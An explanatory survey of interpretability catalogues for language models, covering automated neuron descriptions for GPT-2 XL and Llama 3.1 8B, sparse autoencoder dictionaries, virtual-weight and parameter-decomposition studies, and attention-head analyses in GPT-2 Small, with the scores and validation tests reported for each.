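The average score was 0.151, according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a description accounts for on the scored text, after the best rescaling. That share is about 2% for a score of 0.151 and 64% for a score of 0.8. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, while "the vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly. Huang and colleagues give the number above 0.8 as about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total.

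Scores were lower in later layers and for larger models. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

A low score may mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern, or that the neuron has no pattern that fits in a sentence. One of the team's experiments suggests that the second cause matters a great deal. The researchers started with a random direction in the activations of layer 10 instead of a neuron. GPT-4 described the direction, and they adjusted it so that its activations correlated better with the simulated ones, then repeated both steps. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some improvement was guaranteed because the procedure optimises the score, but the gap is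 large and the same model wrote both sets of descriptions. The directions don't make a better catalogue, though, because they were chosen for being easy to describe and need not cover everything the layer represents.

OpenAI was cautious about the high scores too. A score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Most of the neurons that reached it were "not very interesting", and the team found many interesting ones that GPT-4 did not understand. A description also covers only the text that makes a neuron fire, so two neurons that fire on full stops would get the same label even if one prepares the model to capitalise the next word and the other counts sentences. The score measures a correlation on ordinary text, so even a high-scoring description could fail on unusual text.

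In August 2023 the team found that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of their non-linear function, which introduced errors into the activations. For GPT-2 Small, the median error was 0.009 and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17, according to the team's notice, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The team described the model's behaviour as very similar either way, so the bug is unlikely to explain the low scores.

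### A harder test of the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They read each description as a strict claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and nothing else. For example, the label "years between 2000 and 2003" would be wrong if the neuron failed to fire on "2001" or fired on "pizza".

To test whether each neuron fired on text that fit its description, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. To test whether the neuron also fired on other text, they searched a large body of text for places where it fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and removed the rest.

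On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description (precision), and the description covered 50% of the cases in which the neuron fired (recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not "herself".

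This test is stricter than the original score in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero as firing. A faint response to an unrelated word therefore counts against a label as much as a strong one, whereas correlation depends mostly on the strong responses. That could account for some of the low recall. It doesn't explain the lack of activation on "Thursday", which the original scoring would rarely have caught. If one excerpt in a thousand contains the word that would expose a false label, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

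Labels of this kind are also hard to check because many are vague. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues point out that "related food items" could mean all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza or both.

In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the model uses these neurons as their labels suggest. For example, when GPT-2 XL is given "The year after 2023 is", the researchers could set a supposed year neuron to the value it has when the sentence says 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran such swaps on tasks including unit conversion, verb tense and naming capitals. About 80,000 of the descriptions involved the concepts used in these tasks, such as numbers, verbs and places.

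They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. That alone is weak evidence against the labels, since the behaviour may depend on hundreds of neurons. But they also swapped groups of neurons chosen at random, by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words. Choosing by activations found groups with strong effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Choosing by GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better, so the catalogue was little help in finding the neurons that mattered for these concepts.

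### Llama 3.1 8B: a trained describer

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of a model from Meta. Neurons in this model multiply two signals, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The team therefore described both ends of every neuron's range. For example, one neuron's most negative activations came from text about the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones included some on mentions of the east coast and the eastern Sierra.

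Choi and colleagues trained a model to describe neurons, whereas Bills and colleagues had prompted a general-purpose one. For 2,000 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote 50 candidate descriptions of each end. A simulator scored every candidate on text that GPT-4o-mini had not seen, and the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the highest-scoring description directly. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 candidates for each end of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and the team put the best one for each end in the database.

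Having many candidate labels matters because their quality varies so much. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The poor ones included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The best one listed word fragments containing "ab" and similar letters, such as "stab" and "LAB".

Scoring so many candidates with a large prompted model would have been too expensive, so the simulator was a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The whole catalogue cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

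The team compared the machine's descriptions with those of the best of four human experts, who was also one of the authors. The expert described 100 random neurons from the same excerpts and could revise each description after seeing its score. The machine's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the machine's scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have favoured the machine, so the team scored both sets again with a larger Llama model that it had prompted but not trained for the task. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the machine's descriptions scored higher on 65 neurons.

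The machine-written descriptions kept their lead when the simulator changed, but their scores fell by more than a third, so the scores depend partly on the simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator could learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would make, and so give higher scores to descriptions that people find less useful.

This also makes it hard to say how much better the Llama catalogue is than the GPT-2 XL one. Transluce's scores cluster around 0.5 or higher in each layer, while those of Bills and colleagues were mostly close to 0. But Transluce scored its descriptions on 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones, which gave the strongest responses more weight than the equal mix Bills and colleagues used. The subject model and the source of the text also differed. Transluce directly compared its trained model with an untrained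 GPT-4o-mini, not with GPT-4, and the untrained model would have needed about 150 candidate descriptions to match what the trained one achieved with 50. Scores also changed differently with depth in Llama, where the average fell until layer 11 and then rose.

Transluce built the descriptions into an interface for investigating the model's mistakes. Users can search for neurons by meaning, see which groups of them are active in a conversation, and strengthen or suppress a group to see whether the answer changes. Transluce reports that users found previously unknown spurious associations behind some of the model's known failures. For example, neurons with labels about the Bible were active on unrelated text. This could mean either that an irrelevant concept is interfering with the answer or that the neurons have a second meaning that their labels leave out. Changing the neurons' activations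 can show that they affect the answer, but not which explanation is right.

The team saw signs of the same weakness in its own trials. Steering a model by its neurons requires knowing when a neuron is not relevant, and descriptions based on the strongest activations are least reliable about that. Some of the behaviours the team wanted to explain depended on activations well below the top of a neuron's range.

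### Explainers since 2025

Recent work has mostly applied these methods to dictionary features instead of neurons, partly because the methods have become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that it could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Researchers have also changed what information the explainer model receives and who or what checks its labels.

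One method on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and features, gives the explainer the ten output tokens a feature most promotes, along with the text around its strongest activations (*np_max-act-logits*). This partly addresses OpenAI's complaint that a label describes only what makes a unit fire. For example, the promoted tokens would differ between a full-stop neuron that promotes capitalised words and one that counts sentences.

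In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label features without using example texts. They add a feature's direction to a language model's residual stream while the model processes a fixed request for a description. They train the later layers on thousands of existing pairs of features and labels, and the model can then describe features that were not in the training data. With Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the new description agreed with the existing label for 52% of ordinary test features at layer 16, but for only 27% at layer 53. With the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, agreement was about 5% at the deepest layer tested.

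The existing labels were based on text that strongly activated the neurons, and Meng and colleagues kept only those that another language model judged good. Agreement with these labels therefore shows that the new method can reproduce the old method's better ones. As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that either method's labels are correct.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) explains whole activations rather than labelling a fixed list of units. One language model turns an activation from the residual stream into a paragraph of text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder with sentences in place of active features. It scores an explanation by how much of the activation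 the text preserves, instead of how well the text predicts one unit's activity. It describes activations one at a time, so there is no finite catalogue to complete.

Human checking remains expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) describes how to spend a limited budget on crowd workers who check descriptions of neurons in vision models. It settles on three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, which costs about $2.20 per description and still leaves an expected error of 20–25% in the estimated correlation. At that price, checking one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000, roughly 30 times what Transluce paid to describe and score all of Llama's neurons.

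### A full list of weak labels

The share of neurons examined is 100% in both catalogues, regardless of the quality of the labels. A neuron counts as examined even if its label is uninformative, as with a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that is labelled on Neuronpedia as having "not enough information provided" to determine what it does.

About 0.6% of GPT-2 XL's neurons count as explained if the threshold is a score of 0.8. A lower threshold would raise this share, but even the descriptions that score above 0.8 miss half the cases in which their neurons fire. Llama's descriptions have higher scores, but nobody has run a test like Huang and colleagues' on them at a comparable scale, so the score of 0.61 can't be converted into a share of neurons explained.

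A full list with weak labels is still useful for finding candidates. A researcher looking for neurons that respond to dates can search the descriptions in seconds, then test each match. Finding no match is much less informative, because a model could have many neurons that respond to dates but are labelled as something else. The catalogue therefore can't support a claim that a model has no neuron for some concept, which is what one would most want from a complete list.

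Labelling every neuron also makes it possible to calculate a failure rate over the whole set. Olah's 80% figure for early vision came without a score for each neuron. OpenAI released its descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons, so Huang and colleagues could draw a random sample from the best descriptions and measure how often those were wrong.

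## A one-layer transformer: all 4,096 features of one dictionary

In October 2023, five months after OpenAI labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons, Bricken and colleagues published a dictionary of 4,096 features for a much smaller model and put every entry online. The model is a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team hoped a dictionary would separate such mixtures.

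A one-layer model probably has fewer features than a large one, so a modest dictionary has a better chance of covering them. The model's small size also let the team train it for a long time, on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The MLP layer is followed by little more than the final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score (its logit) and converts the scores into probabilities. A feature's effect on the logits is therefore close to linear, so the researchers could multiply the feature's direction by the weights that follow to see which tokens it makes more likely.

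To train the autoencoders, the researchers ran the model on 40 million excerpts, recorded the neurons' activations at 250 tokens in each, and used about 8 billion of the resulting vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. They put 90 dictionaries online but did most of their analysis on one, A/1, which has eight features for every neuron. For each feature, readers can see text that activates it at different strengths, the tokens it promotes, and how the model's predictions change without it.

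Many features respond to a kind of text, such as DNA sequences, legal language or nutrition statements. Many others respond to one token in one kind of text, such as "<" in HTML. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. In a one-layer model, a feature's label can also describe what it predicts. One feature in the smallest dictionary fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical writing, but also on "special" and "this". All three come before noun phrases, and the feature promotes words like "denominator".

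### The Arabic script feature

Feature 3450 of A/1 responds to Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use. To test this label, Bricken and colleagues needed a way to recognise Arabic script without using the model. They scored each piece of text s by

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

which is positive if s is more likely in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. The score is easy to estimate because Unicode, the standard for encoding text, gives Arabic characters their own blocks.

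Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Their share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Large activations also affect the model's predictions more, so most of the feature's influence comes from text that fits the label.

The 81% is the share of the feature's firings that are on Arabic script, so it doesn't show how much Arabic text the feature misses. Errors in either direction lower the correlation between the feature's activations and the Arabic score, which was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. If the activations and the score were simple on/off signals, the correlation for something this rare would be close to √(p × r), where p is the 81% and r is the share of Arabic tokens on which the feature fires. Then r would be 0.74² / 0.81, or about two-thirds. This estimate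 is rough because the real activations vary in strength.

Other features fire on many of the Arabic tokens that feature 3450 misses. In a random sample, feature 3450 failed to fire on five examples of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), and feature 3134 fired in exactly those places. The model also splits some Arabic letters into two tokens. Feature 3450 typically fires only on the second, while feature 3399 fires on the first. The label "Arabic script" is therefore slightly too broad for feature 3450, and understanding how the model handles Arabic requires looking at several features.

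The autoencoder is trained only on the MLP layer's activations, not on what the model does with them, so the feature's effect on predictions is a separate check on its label. Feature 3450 most strongly promotes tokens that are Arabic characters or pieces of them. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model's continuation matched the label.

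A catalogue of neurons would almost certainly have missed this feature. The neuron whose activations track it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The researchers searched the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly and found Arabic in only one example, for one neuron.

They ran similar tests on features for DNA, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The correlations were 0.8, 0.55 and 0.38. Some of the disagreement came from flaws in the tests. For example, the DNA test rejected sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT", but the feature correctly fired on them. The base64 test accepted strings of hexadecimal digits, for which the dictionary has another feature.

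All four features are unusually easy to check, which the team says is why it chose them. Most of the dictionary needed another kind of test, because nobody can write a simple formula that identifies, for example, text about fantasy games.

### Ratings by a person and by Claude

Of the 4,096 features, 168 never fired on the 100 million tokens Bricken and colleagues checked, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team found almost none of these rare features interpretable and thinks they are a by-product of training the autoencoder. Excluding both groups left 3,636 features to analyze, or 89% of the dictionary.

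Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a sample by hand without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. The team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the unit from all the intervals and the tokens it promoted. He then scored each sampled interval against that interpretation:

| What he judged | Points |
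|---|---|
| His confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the most active tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens did not fit, whether their effects were clearly different in size from the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation was | 0–3 |

The highest possible total is 14, because the extra point is unavailable if all the promoted tokens fit. The median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. That score is hard to reach unless some of the promoted tokens fit, so the typical feature had a recognisable effect as well as a recognisable trigger.

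This large difference comes from a small sample. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. Even if all 162 had been features, they would be 4.5% of the 3,636. Rating every interval for all 3,636 features would have taken about 40,000 judgements.

Weaker activations fit the interpretations less well. Bricken and colleagues suggest this may be because a learned direction is at a slight angle to the one the model uses. The feature would then still activate strongly on the right inputs but also pick up some unrelated activity.

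A rater can also mistake a meaningful feature for a meaningless one. A/1 has three features for base64. One fires mostly on letters and another on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. The researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in base64. They decoded the strings that activated it most and found that they contained ordinary text, while those for the other two features did not. Few people would have discovered this while rating features quickly.

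To cover more of the dictionary, the team adapted OpenAI's automated interpretation method, using Claude 2 to describe each feature and then predict its activations from the description. To write the description, Claude was given 49 examples from across the feature's activation range, along with the tokens the feature most promoted and suppressed. It then predicted the feature's activations on 60 short examples. A third of these contained a token that strongly activates the feature, but in a different context, which makes the test harder for a description that mentions only the token. Claude's predictions were much better for features than for neurons.

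This result depends on the mix of examples. When the team weighted the examples by how often such text occurs, many features' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. If a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and its description wrongly predicts firing on one in 1,000, there will be about 100 false positives for every real firing. A description can therefore identify what a feature responds to and still predict poorly when it fires in ordinary text.

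In another test, Claude used the description to predict the feature's effects. Given a list of tokens, half promoted by the feature and half random, it judged which ones the feature would make more likely. Its average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is not fully independent of the description, because Claude had seen the ten most promoted tokens when writing the description. The test used the next 50 instead, but a good score still partly reflects how much those 50 resemble the first ten.

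### The same test on scrambled weights

A dictionary learned from any function of the text might have features for common words or computer code, simply because the text itself has structure, even if the model had learned nothing. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations.

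When Claude predicted activations from descriptions, the scrambled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of the scrambled model's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", wherever it appeared. Scrambling the weights doesn't stop different tokens from producing different activations, so an autoencoder can still learn to recognise a token. A feature like this is easy to describe, so predictions based on its description will be accurate.

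The remaining features were much worse. They fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code, and scored about the same as the real model's polysemantic neurons. Jermyn also rated the real model higher, partly because the ratings included the promoted tokens. On Claude's test of promoted tokens, the real model's median was 74%, while the scrambled model's was 50%, the same as guessing.

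The control is a serious problem for catalogues that judge an entry only by the text that activates it, including both neuron catalogues described above. A high score on such a test can show that a label is accurate, but not that the unit reflects anything the model learned. The test of promoted tokens is better evidence on that point, and it is easy to run here because the model has only one layer. In a deeper model, a feature also acts through later layers, so its direct effect on the logits may be a small part of what it does.

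### How much of the layer the dictionary recovers

When A/1's reconstruction replaced the MLP layer's real activations, it recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features (32 times as many as A/1), recovered 94.5%, which removes about three-quarters of A/1's shortfall.

Bricken and colleagues advise taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt". They think setting the layer's output to zero is an especially bad baseline, which inflates the percentages. In informal experiments, they got similar percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. They did not publish the data, but the result suggests that a high percentage doesn't require reproducing everything the original layer does.

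The 79% also includes features that have no clear interpretation or may be polysemantic at low activations, so the share a person could explain from the labels is lower by an unknown amount.

The team considered measuring the explained share by replacing the activations with ones that a language model predicts from the descriptions, but found this too expensive. The simplest version would run the language model once for every feature at every token. They estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500–25,000 at 2023 prices. By the same arithmetic, simulating A/1 would cost roughly $500–1,000 per text, and a reliable average would need many texts.

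The larger dictionaries also show that A/1 is incomplete. As the team increased the dictionary size, the autoencoders kept finding new features, which tended to be rarer. One larger dictionary has a series of features that together seem to have memorised "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a standard disclaimer in software licences. The researchers concluded that they had not found every feature even in this one-layer model. Because of feature splitting, they leave open whether there is a fixed number to find.

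### Replications

Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the work on a different one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published his comments with their paper. He found many interpretable features, and 92% of his features were each spread over more than ten neurons. But more than half of the features in his dictionary each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features had nearly the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together, so they were effectively thousands of copies of a single feature, which he could not interpret.

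Nanda's dictionary had no dead features, so the usual check would have counted all these copies as live. He found the same direction when he trained autoencoders from other random starting points, which suggests it comes from the model. When he prevented the autoencoder from using that direction, the rare features clustered around a new one.

In *Reading The Dictionary*, Ayonrinde, Gritsevskiy and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and its dictionaries from scratch. About 70% of their data came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and they added Wikipedia articles in English, French, Arabic, Yoruba and Japanese. They found features for Japanese legal terms and for Arabic words in English text, but struggled to find features whose promoted tokens matched the text that activated them. They guessed that more than half of the features with interpretable activations had no interpretable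 effect on the logits, and suspected that their calculations might contain an error.

This result is much weaker than the original, but the models had very different amounts of training. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained theirs for 28,000 steps, each on 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 1.8 billion tokens in total. The Anthropic model was trained on more than 50 times as many. A model with less training may have learned fewer clean connections between a context and the words that follow. The scrambled model is the extreme case, with recognisable activations but no recognisable effects.

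Their dictionaries also behaved differently as they grew. From 512 features to about 16,000, the number of active features stayed roughly constant, and most of the extra ones were dead or almost dead. The dictionaries could have found everything in the model, or training could equally have failed, since dead features are a common problem in large autoencoders. The count alone isn't enough to tell which.

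### Writing out every connection

Even a perfect dictionary of the MLP layer would leave out the attention layer and would not show how the model's features connect. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to write out all the connections in another one-layer transformer, with 2.9 million parameters. They represented its MLP layer as a transcoder with 4,096 features plus an error term, and kept its four attention heads as they were.

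They then calculated "virtual weights", each of which combines the steps between two parts of the model into a single number. Suppose a feature adds direction d to the residual stream, and the model scores an output token by measuring the stream along direction u. The virtual weight between the feature and the token is the dot product d · u. This weight is the same in every context, so a complete and readable set of virtual weights would be a little like the model's source code.

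Each of the 4,096 features has a virtual weight to each of the 4,096 output tokens, which makes 16.8 million weights. The residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so the directions that determine these weights contain just 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't adjust each virtual weight separately, and some are side effects of others. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection does little harm because other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

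The model has about 331 million virtual weights, counting those through the attention heads and the direct path from input to output. Turner, Wu and Batson estimated how much each one affects the model's predictions and removed those with the least effect first. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. These increases are small relative to the model's loss of about 3.3, but the remaining 15% is still 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

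A looser standard would leave fewer weights. The researchers measured how much a sample of weights helped the predictions, and estimated that 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit. This estimate ignores any interactions between weights when many are removed at once. The researchers concluded that tokens and transcoder features are probably the wrong units for a short description of this model. Several of the transcoder's features were still polysemantic, and the attention heads probably were too.

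Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided many of these connections by training models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few inputs and outputs. For each of several hand-made tasks, they then removed the parts of the model not needed for the task. The remaining parts often included neurons for natural concepts, with a few understandable connections. This explains the selected tasks but not the rest of the model. Turner, Wu and Batson also cite a replication by Drori, who found that such circuits can be small and interpretable but unfaithful to how the model computes its answer.

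### Splitting the parameters of a four-layer model

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights of an ordinary model instead of its activations. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied one version to GPT-2 Small and found parts that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball", but they did not decompose the whole model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, came closer to decomposing a whole model, using a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

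Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder Δ:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, V_c, and adds that amount of another direction, U_c, to the output. The sum can have more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent computations in superposition.

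A separate network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each token, and training pushes it to pick as few as possible. To check its choices, the researchers weaken or remove the other subcomponents in different combinations, some random and some found by an optimiser that searches for the most damaging ones. This test is stricter than removing all the others at once. If two subcomponents push the prediction equally hard in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the prediction, so both count as necessary under the stricter test.

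The decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 are in use. The model needs about 205 of them for an average token. The decomposition covers all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers, but not the matrix that converts between tokens and vectors, which holds more than half of the model's parameters.

Bushnaq and colleagues report the loss under different conditions, all without the remainder Δ. They also report how much of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss:

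| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model well. The short explanations, which use only the subcomponents marked as necessary, do much worse, with a loss of 2.94 rather than 2.71. This is a large gap because language models improve slowly late in training, and this one had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training.

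Deliberate attacks caused more damage. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, the divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so the altered predictions bore little resemblance to the original ones. The researchers want better, but not perfect, robustness, since an attacker can combine many tiny, normally irrelevant effects into a large one. They have no firm rule for how much is enough.

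The number of subcomponents in use depended little on how many the researchers provided. When they provided between half and four times the original number, 6,500–7,000 fired at least once in a million tokens. The transcoders they trained for comparison used almost every extra feature. If the result holds for larger models, the number of entries in such a catalogue would be less arbitrary. However, a stable count does not prove that the count is right, since Ayonrinde and colleagues also found a stable count with ordinary autoencoders.

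To test whether the subcomponents were interpretable, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several inputs that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The subcomponents did about as well as the features of conventionally trained transcoders when the researchers ignored cases of very low importance. But some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative.

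Few of the subcomponents have been studied closely. The researchers traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her", along with three behaviours of its attention layers. They have not worked out how subcomponents interact through the model's non-linear functions, and they say their explanations of its behaviour are incomplete.

Their work on attention raises a problem for any catalogue of attention heads. One head in the second layer mostly attends to the previous token, so a conventional list would label it a previous-token head. But two subcomponents, each spread across several heads, produce much of this behaviour. When the researchers removed the interaction between the two, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had shown it moderately or strongly.

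## GPT-2 small: every attention head and a dictionary at every layer

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined every attention head in GPT-2 Small, two years before Bushnaq and colleagues found attention behaviour spread across several heads. GPT-2 Small is the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019 and has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

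GPT-2 Small is weak by current standards, but researchers can study it with few resources. Its weights are public, it has about 120 million parameters, and Kissane and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries for it overnight on a single graphics processor. Researchers had also worked out what some of its heads do before anyone trained a dictionary on it, so they can compare a new catalogue with earlier results.

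### An inventory by component

GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, with 3,072 in each layer, or four for each of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists these neurons alongside dictionaries from several makers. The earliest set on the page is Joseph Bloom's. According to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, it has 12 dictionaries for the residual stream, each with 32 features per dimension and trained on 300 million tokens of text.

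| Part of the model | Entries | Maker | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 36,864 neurons | Neuronpedia | |
| Attention heads | 144 heads, inspected by hand | Kissane and colleagues | 2024 |
| Residual stream | 12 dictionaries, 294,912 features | Joseph Bloom | February 2024 |
| Attention outputs | 12 dictionaries, 344,064 features | Kissane and colleagues | March 2024 |
| MLP computation | Transcoders | Dunefsky and colleagues | June 2024 |

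Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, released more dictionaries in May 2024, and OpenAI followed in June. In July Bloom added a set for studying feature splitting. Another release, *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders*, has dictionaries for the MLP outputs and the residual stream at layers 0 to 11, each trained on a billion tokens.

GPT-2 Small probably has more kinds of catalogue than any other language model, though nobody keeps a count. It has neuron lists, dictionaries for each kind of layer and a survey of every attention head, as well as a well-studied circuit on which to test them. Other models have far larger catalogues: the two main sets for GPT-2 Small contain about 640,000 features in total, while the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 34 million.

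### Features of the attention layers

Each head in GPT-2 Small gathers information from earlier tokens into a vector of 64 numbers. The layer joins its 12 heads' vectors end to end, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the joined vector before this multiplication, while each head's 64 numbers are still separate. They used one autoencoder per layer rather than one per head because several heads may represent a feature together.

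Two authors then reviewed 30 random live features from each layer. For each feature, they looked at the 20 excerpts that activated it most, random excerpts that activated it less, the tokens it promoted, and the earlier tokens the information had come from. They counted a feature as interpretable only if they noticed a clear pattern in all 20 top excerpts and throughout the random ones.

On average, 80% of the features passed. The share was 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4, at least 80% in half of the layers, and only 60% in layer 8. These figures are imprecise because only 30 features were rated per layer, and the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77%. The review covered 360 features, or about 0.1% of the total. The raters were also judging their own dictionaries, and they did not mix in neurons for comparison, as Jermyn had in his blind ratings.

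The dictionaries recovered between 76% (layer 8) and 99% (layer 0) of their layers' contributions, measured against an output of zero.

Kissane and colleagues repeatedly found three families of features in GPT-2 Small and the other models they studied. Some features track the local context, such as being inside a question, and others track the general topic, such as pets. The third family performs induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If "black" was followed by "board" earlier and then appears again, an induction feature promotes "board". The researchers found hundreds of these, each for a particular next token. They had not seen any reports of induction features in MLP dictionaries and suspected that only attention layers have them.

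### From features to heads

A feature's direction in one of these dictionaries has 768 numbers, which divide into 12 slices of 64, one for each head. The length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes. Kissane and colleagues define head k's share of feature i as

share = ‖d_i,k‖ / (‖d_i,1‖ + ‖d_i,2‖ + … + ‖d_i,12‖)

where d_i,k is the slice of the direction that belongs to head k. Suppose a feature has a slice of length 0.8 for one head, 0.6 for a second and zero for the rest. The first head's share is 0.8/1.4, or 57%, and the second's is 43%. If all 12 heads contributed equally, each would have a share of about 8%.

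Robert Krzyzanowski looked for a common theme among the ten features with the highest shares for each head. In layers 0 to 3, most of these features responded to single tokens, pairs of tokens or simple grammatical patterns. In the middle layers they were more abstract, with groups for reasoning, time and distance. The last layer mostly made grammatical adjustments. Krzyzanowski also rediscovered several heads that other researchers had already described, mostly without knowing in advance which ones those were.

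Head 8.1 (head 1 of layer 8) has one of the clearest themes. All ten of its features involve copying a preposition, such as "with" or "from", that appeared earlier in the text.

Head 10.2 performs at least two unrelated tasks. Some of its features copy a digit from earlier, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", while others predict the jumble of characters at the end of a web address. The researchers checked this without a dictionary by writing test sentences for both tasks and removing each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

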